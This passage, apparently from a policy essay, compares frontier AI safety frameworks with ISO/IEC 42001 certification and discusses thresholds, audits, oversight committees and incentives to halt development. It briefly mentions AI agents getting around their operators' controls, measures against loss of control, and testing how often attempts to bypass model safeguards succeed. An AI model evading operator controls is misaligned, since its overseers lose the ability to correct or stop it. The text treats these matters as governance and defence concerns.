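| Risk criteria | Both for having criteria; neither for whether they are strict enough | 6.1 | Capability thresholds |
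| Capability evaluation | Framework | 9.1 leaves the choice of measurements to the company | OpenAI's indicative thresholds, set before testing |
| Choice of safeguards | Both for the choice; neither for whether it is sufficient | 6.1.3, 8.3 | Anthropic's ASL-3 protections |
| Acceptance of residual risk | Both for who accepts it; neither for whether they should | 6.1.3 | Approval by Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
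| Incident reporting | Both, in part | Annex A, information for interested parties | Microsoft's internal reporting channels |
| Public disclosure | Framework | 7.4 leaves the choice of audience to the company | Anthropic's risk reports; OpenAI's published test results |

The standard works best for the routine parts of running an organisation. ISO has used nearly the same clauses for quality and information security for years, so auditors know what counts as good evidence. For example, an auditor can pick a fault from the company's log and ask for its cause, the correction, and proof that someone later checked whether the correction worked. A safety framework could include such rules too, since frontier AI does not make it harder to keep records or audit a process. Most companies have left them out, perhaps because they cover these matters in other policies.

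Both instruments let an outsider check who is responsible for what. Under the standard, however, if a management system covers only part of an organisation, "top management" means the people who direct that part. A developer that certified only its chat product could therefore let the head of that product, rather than the chief executive, accept the remaining risk.

Frameworks address dangerous capabilities better than certification does because they name specific ones. A certified company could satisfy clause 9.1 by measuring its chatbot's accuracy and customer complaints, without testing whether the model could help someone make a pathogen. Frameworks also commit companies to publishing some information, whereas a certified company can keep its risk assessment private.

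For risk criteria, safeguards and residual risk, an auditor can confirm that a company has set a risk tolerance and used it, but has no outside figure to compare that tolerance with. NIST, the American standards agency, has mapped its guidance on AI risk to a late draft of ISO/IEC 42001. The mapping links clause 6.1 to deciding how much risk management is needed "based on the organization's risk tolerance".

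Safeguards raise the same difficulty. Clause 6.1.3, as quoted in Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Requirements Explained*, requires a company to "determine all controls that are necessary" for the risk treatment it has chosen. An auditor can check the resulting list for missing items, but would need evidence of how well a filter blocks questions about weapons to judge whether that filter is good enough. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* adds that management must approve how the company will handle significant risks. A signature proves that a manager approved the plan, but not that the plan is careful.

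### What frameworks and risk standards can learn from each other

The most detailed comparison of frameworks with standards covers the neighbouring standards on risk management. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with four main texts: ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk; ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI; ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety in standards; and ISO 14971, on medical devices.

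The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the comparison in October 2025. Its 23 authors followed the usual stages of risk management in order: setting responsibilities and risk criteria, then identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks. At each stage they looked for what one kind of document contained and the other lacked. Because the comparison is based on published texts, it cannot show how well any company manages risk in practice.

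Ziosi and colleagues found that companies rarely justify their thresholds. Under ISO/IEC 23894, an organisation setting its risk criteria should consider how it will define and measure consequences and likelihood, and how it will treat several risks in combination. Ziosi and colleagues count Anthropic among the most explicit companies because it said it had loosely modelled its safety levels on American rules for handling dangerous pathogens. That explains where the idea of levels came from, but gives no reason to think that any particular level is in the right place.

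The frameworks also seldom connect thresholds to the severity and likelihood of harm. A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but the risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would cause. Without those links, readers cannot tell whether a company's highest threshold for biological weapons carries as much risk as its highest threshold for automated research. They also cannot tell how a test result relates to real-world risk. If a model's score on virology questions rises from 50 to 70 per cent, the chance of an attack might double or barely change.

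The word "risk" has more than one meaning. In ISO 31000 it is the effect, good or bad, of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In ISO 14971 it combines the probability of harm with its severity. OpenAI refers to marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline. Two auditors could honestly reach different conclusions about the same model if one judged the total danger and the other only the increase.

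OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. Requiring a risk to be measurable makes the framework easier to check but could exclude a serious danger that nobody yet knows how to test for.

Medical-device makers follow a stricter rule on comparisons under ISO 14971. They may reuse the risk analysis of a similar device only after systematically examining how the differences could create hazards. Anthropic and Meta also compare their models with others when deciding what to test, but Ziosi and colleagues could not establish whether the companies examine the differences in this way.

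The frameworks had useful features that the standards lacked or rarely included. These included outside testing of models, channels for reporting serious incidents, staged release, filters against misuse, and early-warning tests, which spare a company from studying every possible danger in full depth. Some companies also test models with extra tools attached, because customers or attackers are likely to add them later.

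Ziosi and colleagues mostly set aside ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, not only risk management. That omission weakens two of their contrasts. They found no explicit treatment of incident reporting in ISO 31000 or ISO/IEC 23894, but Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on outside reports of harm and on telling users about incidents. And according to Schellman, a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 must consider likelihood and impact and compare the result with the company's criteria. If the certificate covers the model, the developer must therefore record a likelihood for the danger internally, even if its public framework gives none.

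ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 also give guidance rather than requirements that a company can be certified against. The comparison is therefore better evidence of gaps in how the frameworks describe risk management than of what a certification audit would add.

### Grading the frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure these gaps by grading all 12 frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. The researchers work or worked at SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk.

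The researchers used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. Each group counted for a quarter of the total, and within each group they gave more weight to criteria they considered more important. A framework scored 0 on a criterion it did not mention and 100 on one it addressed in an exemplary way, with five possible scores in between. A firm promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

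Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical framework that matched the best company on each criterion.

| Group of criteria | Median score | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
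| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The ceilings are more informative than the low medians. Governance has the highest ceiling, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. For example, G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, promises annual external audits of its compliance, and Naver, a South Korean company, gives its board or a risk committee the final decision. Risk analysis has the lowest ceiling, because even combining the best passages from all 12 frameworks would not produce a good method. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the governance gap may exist because companies have not adopted existing practices, and the risk analysis gap because nobody has yet invented the practices. This fits the table of functions, in which the standard is most useful for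 organisational work and neither instrument can settle how much risk is too much.

The weakest areas were more specific:

- Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, and the other three scored no more than 10 per cent.
- No company reached 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.
- The median score was 6 per cent for measures against loss of control, in which a model acts against its developers' wishes and they cannot stop it.
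- Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.
- All 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside assessors' findings.

These scores measure what companies have written, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. A company could score well for having thresholds even if they were far too high, and a careful company that published little would score badly. The choice of criteria also affects the ranking. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 in this study, but AI Lab Watch, which also assesses companies' wider safety work, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20.

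The study has other weaknesses. One researcher scored each criterion first and others then reviewed the scores, so the study could not measure how often independent scorers would agree. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so readers can check the scoring.

The grades also went out of date quickly. Anthropic earned full marks in the study for stating how often it would test its models, because version 2.2 of its policy had numerical triggers. It dropped those triggers in February 2026. Similarly, version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that accelerates progress to, for example, twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 refers only to "substantially accelerating" progress compared with historical rates.

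A company may have good reasons for such changes, since a badly chosen number can be worse than none. But the changes show how hard it is to meet the stability condition. The most checkable wording in a framework is often tied to a particular way of measuring AI, and companies tend to remove that wording when the measurement no longer suits them.

### Working back from a limit on risk

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from an earlier SaferAI proposal. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, want developers to rebuild their safety frameworks on methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Siméon Campos also co-wrote the grading study and the Oxford-led comparison, so the agreement among the three works is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

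Campos and colleagues would have a developer start with a risk tolerance, the most risk it may create, whereas most frameworks start with a capability and attach safeguards to it. Experts would then describe, step by step, how a model could contribute to a disaster and estimate the probability of each step. The developer would use those estimates to derive thresholds for two kinds of indicator. Key risk indicators measure the danger, for example through a model's score on hacking tasks, and key control indicators measure how well the safeguards work. Whenever a risk indicator reached its threshold, the corresponding control indicator would have to reach its threshold too.

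An invented example shows how the three numbers depend on one another. Suppose the tolerance is a 1 per cent chance per year of a model-enabled cyberattack that causes $500 million of damage. Experts estimate a 20 per cent chance that a capable group will try to use the model for such an attack in a given year. If the safeguards fail to stop the group, the model gives it a 30 per cent chance of success. Without safeguards, the annual risk would be 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent. To bring it down to 1 per cent, the safeguards must stop the group at least five times in six, or about 83 per cent of the time. If the next model raised the chance of success to 60 per cent, the safeguards would have to work about 92 per cent of the time.

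This would supply the justification that Ziosi and colleagues found missing. A critic could dispute the 20 per cent or the 30 per cent, and everyone could see how a different estimate would change the required safeguards. If the developer could not meet the requirement, it would have to pause development.

Campos and colleagues propose that developers do most of this work before the final training run. By then a company can roughly predict the model's capabilities, but it does not yet have a finished product and a release date that would tempt it to lower its standards. They would also require a risk register, a continuously updated record that lists each risk's named owner, current measurements, safeguards and remaining danger. An auditor could check it much as auditors check other records under ISO/IEC 42001.

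### Whether acceptable risk should be a number

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is the hardest function to formalise. ISO/IEC 42001 does not prescribe a method. According to Speeki, a vendor that publishes guidance on the standard, a company may describe its risks in words, scores or probabilities, provided it is consistent and documents what it does.

Campos and colleagues argue for numerical safety limits, using aviation as their main example. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures, which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely, to fewer than one per billion flight hours. That is equivalent to one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. A manufacturer cannot relax the limit because a competitor has, or meet it by calling its aircraft "acceptably safe".

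When a company states its risk tolerance as a number, the public can also see what it is being asked to accept. Campos and colleagues give the example of "no more than 10% chance per year" that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such event would be about 65 per cent. Many people would object to that and could explain exactly why, but they would find it much harder to argue with a company that promised only to keep the risk "acceptable".

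For the same reason, Campos and colleagues think regulators should ideally set the tolerance through a democratic process. Until then, they want each developer to consult the public, publish its own figure and explain any large departure from the norms of other industries.

Some developers already put numbers on severity. OpenAI considers harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. xAI has used a much lower threshold for misuse, at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither company specifies how likely such an event would have to be before the company stopped. A severity threshold doesn't limit risk unless it comes with a probability, because almost any powerful technology has some chance of contributing to a disaster.

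The argument against numerical risk limits is that frontier AI lacks the data that make them work in aviation. Engineers estimate whether a new aircraft meets the limit by combining the failure rates of its parts, rather than by flying it for a billion hours. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion. This method works because similar parts have long records and engineers understand how one failure leads to another. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted catastrophes, and the people who might cause one will change their methods to get past the safeguards.

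Campos and colleagues concede much of this. They write that the field still lacks a detailed understanding of how AI could cause real-world harm, and that current methods cannot rigorously show that safeguards keep risk below a chosen tolerance.

In the cyberattack example, suppose the safeguards fail one time in ten, so the estimated annual risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6 per cent, which is below the 1 per cent limit. If each of the three estimates could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from about 0.02 to 16 per cent. The company would then learn almost nothing from the calculation about whether it had met its limit. A manager who wanted to release the model could also choose the lower end of each range without obviously lying.

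A company that releases a model accepts some level of risk whether or not it writes the level down. Poor data make a verbal judgement as unreliable as a numerical one, and the verbal judgement hides the disagreement. This supports publishing numerical estimates more than it supports using them as a pass mark. A range from 0.02 to 16 per cent is useful to a board, which might reasonably decide that even a small chance of the upper figure is too much. An auditor would have no sound basis for passing or failing the company on that range.

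Numerical requirements are more practical for safeguards. Stelling and colleagues give the example of a rule that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to get past a model's protections may succeed, but they found no framework with a measurable requirement of this kind. If 299 randomly chosen attempts all failed, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the success rate was below 1 per cent. However, attackers do not choose their attempts at random, and even with a success rate of 1 per cent, someone who made 299 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule would therefore also need to cover how quickly the company detects and blocks persistent attackers, which testers can measure too.

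An auditor could therefore hold a developer to numerical requirements for its safeguards now. For the risk of catastrophe, an auditor could check that the developer wrote down its estimate before the decision, gave a range, named who made the estimate and compared it with a limit set in advance. Experts would still have to judge whether the estimate was right, and they may disagree. If developers also recorded forecasts of smaller, more frequent events, such as successful attacks on their safeguards, outsiders could gradually learn whose estimates deserve trust.

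### Committees that never change a decision

A company can formalise oversight and still ignore it. It can set up a risk committee with a written mandate, monthly meetings and full minutes, and an auditor would find everything in order even if the chief executive went on making the same decisions as before. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, showed that companies can adopt a system of good practices without improving faster than their competitors.

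Campos and colleagues warn that without regular independent checks, risk management can "become purely performative". They propose separating the people who make risky decisions from those who advise on them, and both from the auditors, who would report to the board. This gives the auditors some protection from pressure, but it also creates more roles and committees, each of which could exist only on paper.

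Research on AI oversight has done little to resolve the problem. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications built on language models. It found that writers often call for human oversight without specifying who should review a decision, what evidence the reviewer should see, or whether the reviewer can overrule anyone. It also found that researchers had mostly argued for such mechanisms rather than measured their effects. The studies concern AI used in settings such as hospitals and banks rather than at frontier developers, but the same questions apply to a developer's safety committee.

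A company can have a safety committee with limited power to challenge management. In their grading study, Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent for having an advisory committee, its Safety Advisory Group, but only 50 per cent for having a body that can challenge management, partly because OpenAI's leaders can make decisions without the group's participation.

Counting refusals would be a poor way to measure a committee's influence. A committee that approved all 20 releases it reviewed might approve anything put to it, or staff might have fixed every serious problem beforehand because they knew the committee would ask about it. If auditors rewarded refusals, a committee could turn down a few unimportant proposals to look independent.

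An auditor could learn more by comparing each proposal with the decision that followed. The company would keep the version that staff submitted, the evidence the committee saw and when it saw it, the committee's advice, any dissent, and management's reasons for departing from the advice. If the committee regularly received 200 pages the evening before a release, or if its advice never led to another test or a stronger safeguard, the auditor would have good reason to doubt that the committee influenced decisions. Private interviews with members would help reveal cases where managers had decided before the meeting.

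This would not prove what management would have done without the committee, and a determined company could also fake the disagreements. But faking them for years, with consistent records and several people willing to lie about them, is much harder than writing a mandate. At OpenAI, an auditor could start by asking how often and why leaders had made decisions without the Safety Advisory Group.

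## Ways to combine the two

Outside auditors could check a developer's safety framework in four main ways. The developer could include the framework in the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 management system, so that certification auditors check it. It could commission a separate compliance review. A standards body could write a new certifiable standard for frontier AI. Or developers could accept graded audits, in which the auditors state how much confidence their findings deserve. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, introduced the idea of graded audits in January 2026.

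| Design | Who writes the criteria | Who checks | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework inside the certified management system | The company, on top of the standard's own requirements | An accredited certification body | A nonconformity, then suspension or loss of the certificate if the company does not correct it |
| Separate compliance review | The company | A reviewer the company hires | Whatever the company has promised, from nothing to a delayed release |
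| New frontier standard | A standards committee | A certification body, if the standard is certifiable | The same as under ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Graded audits | The company, regulators and the industry, with auditors choosing the tests | Independent auditors, several of them at the higher levels | A critical report or a downgraded certification |

None of these gives the outside checker the power to stop a model. A law could add that power. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, by the campaign group Transparency Coalition, describes how legislators have begun to take an interest in audits.

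### A safety framework inside a certified management system

The first design needs no new institution, because certification auditors already check whether a company follows its own policies. If a company adopts its safety framework as part of its AI policy, and the certificate's scope includes training, internal use and release, then breaking a promise in the framework becomes a nonconformity.

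Snowflake's vendor guide *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Explained* describes many AI governance programmes as "policy-first and process-weak". The criticism fits most safety frameworks, and adopting ISO/IEC 42001 would add the internal audits and correction of faults they lack.

Certification bodies already accept scopes built around particular models. Gauthier and Leist report that Schellman accepted one for IBM's Granite models. IBM built those models for business use, so this is more a precedent for model-specific scopes than for auditing dangerous capabilities.

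The company could also cite the framework, with its version number, in its statement of applicability. The certificate has to identify the version of that statement, so an outsider could at least see that something had changed.

### One threshold from policy to correction

A hypothetical developer has a framework that, like Anthropic's, sets a threshold for models that can significantly help someone with a science degree make a biological weapon. The framework forbids the developer from releasing such a model, or letting anyone but testers use it, until specified safeguards work.

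Top management adopts the framework as part of the AI policy under clause 5. The auditor would ask for the approved text, the record of who approved it and when, and any earlier versions. The auditor would also ask a few testers what they would do with an alarming result. If they did not know, the company would not have put its policy into practice.

"Significantly help" is too vague to audit, so the risk assessment under clause 6 has to turn it into paired measures of danger and safeguards, as Campos and colleagues propose. For example, the developer could have volunteers with science degrees attempt a harmless laboratory task that resembles part of the work on a weapon. The model would reach the threshold if volunteers who used it completed at least twice as many steps as volunteers who had only the internet. The safeguards would be good enough if fewer than 1 in 100 attempts by skilled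 testers got a full answer to a dangerous question.

The auditor would ask for the entry in the risk register, the name of the person who owns the risk, the experts' estimates behind both numbers, and the signature accepting the remaining risk. The dates are especially important because the auditor can use them to check whether the company chose "twice as many" after seeing a model score 1.9. That is easier than judging whether "twice as many" is the right figure.

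The assessment should also record what the company will do if it cannot make the safeguards work that well. Campos and colleagues point out that few safeguards exist for the most serious AI risks, so a developer may have to limit what its models can do to stay within its risk tolerance.

In March a new model scores 2.4, well over the threshold. For clause 8, on operation, the auditor would want the test protocol, the raw results and the identifier of the version tested. Later the auditor would check that the company released that version.

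The auditor should also look for models that nobody tested. The company's list of tests will not include them, so the auditor would start from the records of computing use. If those records show 12 large training runs and the list contains 11 models, the company has to account for the remaining run.

An auditor can verify the halt by checking the access logs to see whether only testers used the model between the day of the result and the day the safeguards passed. This check doesn't require the auditor to judge any questions about biology.

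In May the company's internal auditors, who do not report to the testing team, examine the same threshold under clause 9. They find that a software update switched off the filter on staff accounts for nine days, after the safeguards had passed their tests and while staff were using the model for ordinary work. The certification auditor would ask for the internal audit plan, the internal auditors' reporting lines and their notes. An internal audit programme that covered only the customer-support chatbot should also lead to a finding, because the plan has to reflect how important each process is.

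The finding then goes to top management. The standard requires management reviews only at planned intervals, but the framework can set a deadline, such as five working days for any safeguard failure, and the auditor can then hold the company to it. As evidence, the auditor would use the papers the managers received, the dates they received them, their decisions and any dissent. If the managers knew about the fault and let staff keep using the unfiltered model, the auditor could compare that decision with the framework, which forbids it.

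Under clause 10, the company turns the filter back on, searches nine days of conversations for dangerous requests, and investigates why the filter was off. It finds that updates reset the security settings. The auditor would ask for the analysis of the cause, the new update procedure, and a test some weeks later showing that the next update left the filter on. The auditor would also ask whether the company had checked its other products for the same fault.

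Sometimes the correction should go back as far as the risk assessment. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that accept very long inputs. Such a model can pick up dangerous knowledge from documents a user supplies, even if its developer kept that knowledge out of the training data. If the search of the conversations revealed a user supplying such documents, the developer would have to reconsider which tests and safeguards the model needs.

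Finally, the auditor must decide how serious the nine-day lapse was. It might be minor, because the company found and corrected it, or major, because the filter was the main protection.

Most of this evidence is dates, logs, names and decisions, which certification auditors handle well. They would need a technical expert to judge whether the laboratory trial was sound. Even with one, they would have to accept the company's threshold as given, and their report would normally remain confidential.

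### A separate compliance review

A compliance review also uses the company's framework as its criteria, but involves no certificate. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) explains how a developer could commission one and distinguishes it from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough to control the risks.

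Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm as possible reviewers. The Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) rate highly on managing risk, reviewing compliance and handling sensitive information, but know little about frontier AI. Evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research know frontier AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared. Because no kind of firm rates highly on both compliance review and knowledge of frontier AI, Homewood and colleagues suggest mixed teams, such as an accounting firm that subcontracts to an evaluation organisation.

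The reviewers could start with organisation charts and board minutes, which are cheap to collect and fairly safe to share. These show only how the company intends to govern itself, while internal procedures and approval emails show more of what happens in practice. Reviewers could also interview staff, watch them work, read system logs and test models. Each addition makes the findings more reliable but increases the cost and the risk of a leak.

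Employees may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers, but they may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because a delayed release would reduce the value of their shares. Homewood and colleagues recommend anonymous surveys, private interviews and clear instructions about what confidentiality agreements allow.

To check a vague commitment, the company or its reviewer would first break it down into controls. In one mock example, the commitment is to keep the company's safety argument accurate after it releases a model. The controls include appointing two people to monitor the argument, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. A reviewer can answer yes or no to whether the company met each control. But the company could meet them all and still have an outdated safety argument, if the two people missed something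 or the meeting lasted only five minutes. The controls in the biology example are stronger because some of them measure results, such as how often attacks succeed.

Homewood and colleagues offer companies three levels of ambition.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Accounting firm | Accounting firm and evaluation organisation | Accounting firm and several specialists |
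| Evidence | Charts, minutes and similar documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also logs, direct observation and technical tests |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay | Delay until it complies in a few key areas | Delay until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

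The minimalist version would give outsiders less assurance than an accredited certificate, because the company would choose when the review happens, the reviewers would look mainly at the company's intentions, and a bad result would have no set consequence. Homewood and colleagues consider it a reasonable first step because it is cheap and may get a reluctant company started. However, a company could also stop there and advertise the review for years.

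The comprehensive version could do more than certification to bring about a halt. Before the review, the company would define which actions it will delay, such as releasing a model or using it internally, and which failures will trigger the delay. However, Homewood and colleagues also let the company decide which findings it agrees with before it delays anything, so a company in a hurry could dispute a finding to avoid the delay. It would be better to name in advance a person or body outside the executive team, such as a board committee, to settle disagreements.

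### A standard written for frontier AI

In both of those designs the company writes the rules, whereas a new standard would shift at least some of that work to a committee. Ziosi and colleagues favour combining the systematic methods of existing risk standards with the thresholds and triggers of safety frameworks, and make recommendations for future standards on frontier AI.

Work on such a standard was under way in the United States by June 2026. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited companies, officials, academics and civil-society groups to join the project "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI" at INCITS, a committee that develops information-technology standards. The framework is meant to cover every stage of managing risks from the most advanced general-purpose systems, including the risk that they help create advanced cyber or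 biological threats.

Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has publicly backed the project and was due to chair a session on it at ANSI's conference in July. The forum's support brings in people who know how developers test their models. But the forum is the companies' own association, so it has an interest in what the standard requires, as the chemical industry's association did with Responsible Care. A formal committee should be harder for one industry to control if people from outside the industry have the time and money to attend.

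ANSI describes the planned document as a framework and does not mention certification. The document could therefore be guidance, like ISO 31000, in which case auditors would have nothing to certify against.

Other projects could supply parts of a frontier standard. According to Indiplomacy (2026), Singapore proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red-teaming generative AI, in April 2026. It would apply to ordinary generative systems as well as frontier models, but common test methods would make results easier to compare. NIST has been drafting a preliminary text for a standard on testing and evaluating AI, and Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responded to its outline.

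Later in 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of frontier models. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they concern AI agents that get around their operators' controls. Under the practices, developers should shut down the unwanted behaviour, confirm that they have contained it before letting agents resume work, and notify the government. This resembles a halt clause with a condition for restarting. A standards committee could turn the practices into requirements with little rewriting.

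A certifiable frontier standard could require every developer to have a written halt rule, test models before internal use, and keep computing records that let auditors find untested models. Developers could no longer delete these basic requirements, but they would still choose their own thresholds. The committee would therefore not have to set a universal limit on danger, which it might never agree on.

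### Graded audits

AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, led policy research at OpenAI until 2024. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that the institute had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million by its launch, some of it from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute does not mainly intend to carry out audits itself, though it plans some pilot audits.

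*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and the best practice in the industry. These criteria are broader than those of a compliance review, so a company that followed a weak framework perfectly could still do badly.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because looking at only one part can mislead. For example, a developer might protect its model's public interface well but store the weights on a poorly secured system. An auditor who tested only the interface would report good security and miss the greater danger that someone could steal the weights.

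Each audit would have one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The level describes how sure the auditors are of their conclusion and is not a safety grade. Auditors could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, with some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; practice that differs from the documents; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
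| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to models, computing records, internal safety arguments and staff | Careless practice; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas the auditors did not sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
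| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; independent teams, unannounced inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditors take on trust. At AAL-1, they largely believe what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they gather their own evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests, but assume the company is not actively deceiving them. At AAL-3, they can detect most deception, and someone other than the company has to pay them. AAL-4 is for situations where even determined cheating must not succeed, such as an agreement on AI safety between the United States and China.

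Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year. They thought that if serious investment began soon, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. METR's 11-week assessment at Anthropic had several features of AAL-2, including interviews and computing data, though it addressed one question rather than the company's practices as a whole.

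Audits at the higher levels would also handle changes differently from ISO/IEC 42001 audits. Each certification would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safeguards in use. If one of them changed materially, the certification would automatically lose some or all of its force until the auditors had reviewed it again. Deciding what counts as a material change is difficult, and Brundage and colleagues admit there is no consensus on it. If every small update counted, the certification would be under review almost permanently.

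The paper proposes no fixed penalty for a bad result. The company would normally have a chance to fix problems before publication. If it refused access without a good reason, the auditors should assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. Pressure to improve would have to come from elsewhere, and The Decoder reports that Brundage expects large customers to demand audits before buying and insurers to demand them before writing policies.

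Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that might carry out these audits or profit from them, including METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the AI Underwriting Company, which also helps fund AVERI. They probably know the practical problems better than anyone else, but other people should check their estimates of the costs and benefits.

### Whether a certificate makes a halt more credible

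Suppose a company's safety framework requires it to stop work on a model. Stopping would cost the company $300 million, while breaking the rule would cost it $100 million in reputation. If nothing else is at stake, the company saves $200 million by breaking the rule.

Now suppose the framework is inside the certified management system, and losing the certificate would cost a further $400 million in lost customers. Let *p* be the probability that the auditors detect the breach and the company loses its certificate as a result. The reputation is lost in any case, so breaking the rule costs 100 + 400*p* on average. Halting is cheaper only if

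100 + 400*p* > 300,

which means that *p* must exceed 0.5. The certificate can therefore change the decision, but only if the company thinks it is more likely than not to lose it. Other assumptions move the figure considerably.

| Situation | Cost of breaking the rule, in millions | When halting is cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 100 | Never |
| The case above | 100 + 400*p* | *p* above 0.5 |
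| The public learns of the breach only if the company loses its certificate | 500*p* | *p* above 0.6 |
| Insurers require the certificate too, so losing it costs 800 | 100 + 800*p* | *p* above 0.25 |
| A longer halt that costs 600 | 100 + 400*p* | Never |

The last row may matter most. A certificate might lead a company to stop for a few weeks, but even a very thorough auditor could not make a year-long halt worthwhile at these prices.

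*p* also depends on whether detection leads to withdrawal of the certificate. Suppose the company breaks the rule in March, finishes the missing safeguards in July and has its audit in September. The auditors may well notice, because a competent team would look at the newest model first. But the company has already corrected the fault, and certification bodies mainly withdraw certificates from companies that fail to correct their faults. If the chance of detection were 90 per cent and the chance that detection led to withdrawal were 40 per cent, *p* would be 0.36, and the company would do better to break the rule. Evidence from other industries suggests that auditors may also be reluctant to withdraw a certificate from a company that pays them.

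All of this assumes that the rule stays the same, but the company wrote the rule and can usually amend it. Suppose that, the week before it would have to stop, the company raises the threshold so that its model no longer reaches it. The auditors would then find that the company had followed its policy, and it would keep its certificate. Even if the public objected to the change as strongly as to an open breach, the company would lose only $100 million, compared with $300 million if it stopped.

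Better auditing cannot restore the incentive to halt, because the value of *p* no longer matters. It can even make things slightly worse, since a company that expects auditors to catch a breach has more reason to rewrite the rule first.

The solution is to exempt models already in training from any amendment that loosens a halt rule. The old rule would then still govern the model in question, and *p* would matter again. The company could put this limit in its own framework, but it could then amend the limit as well, so someone else has to impose it. Customers could write it into their contracts, or a frontier standard could require it of every certified developer. This requirement is perhaps the best argument for a new standard, because the committee could adopt it without agreeing on how dangerous a model may be.

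Such a limit would sometimes be inconvenient, for example if a company discovered that its threshold was badly worded, as Anthropic did in April 2026, and wanted to correct it immediately. The standard could allow the change if an independent reviewer agreed that it was a correction and did not permit anything the company had plainly meant to forbid.

### Objections to combining them

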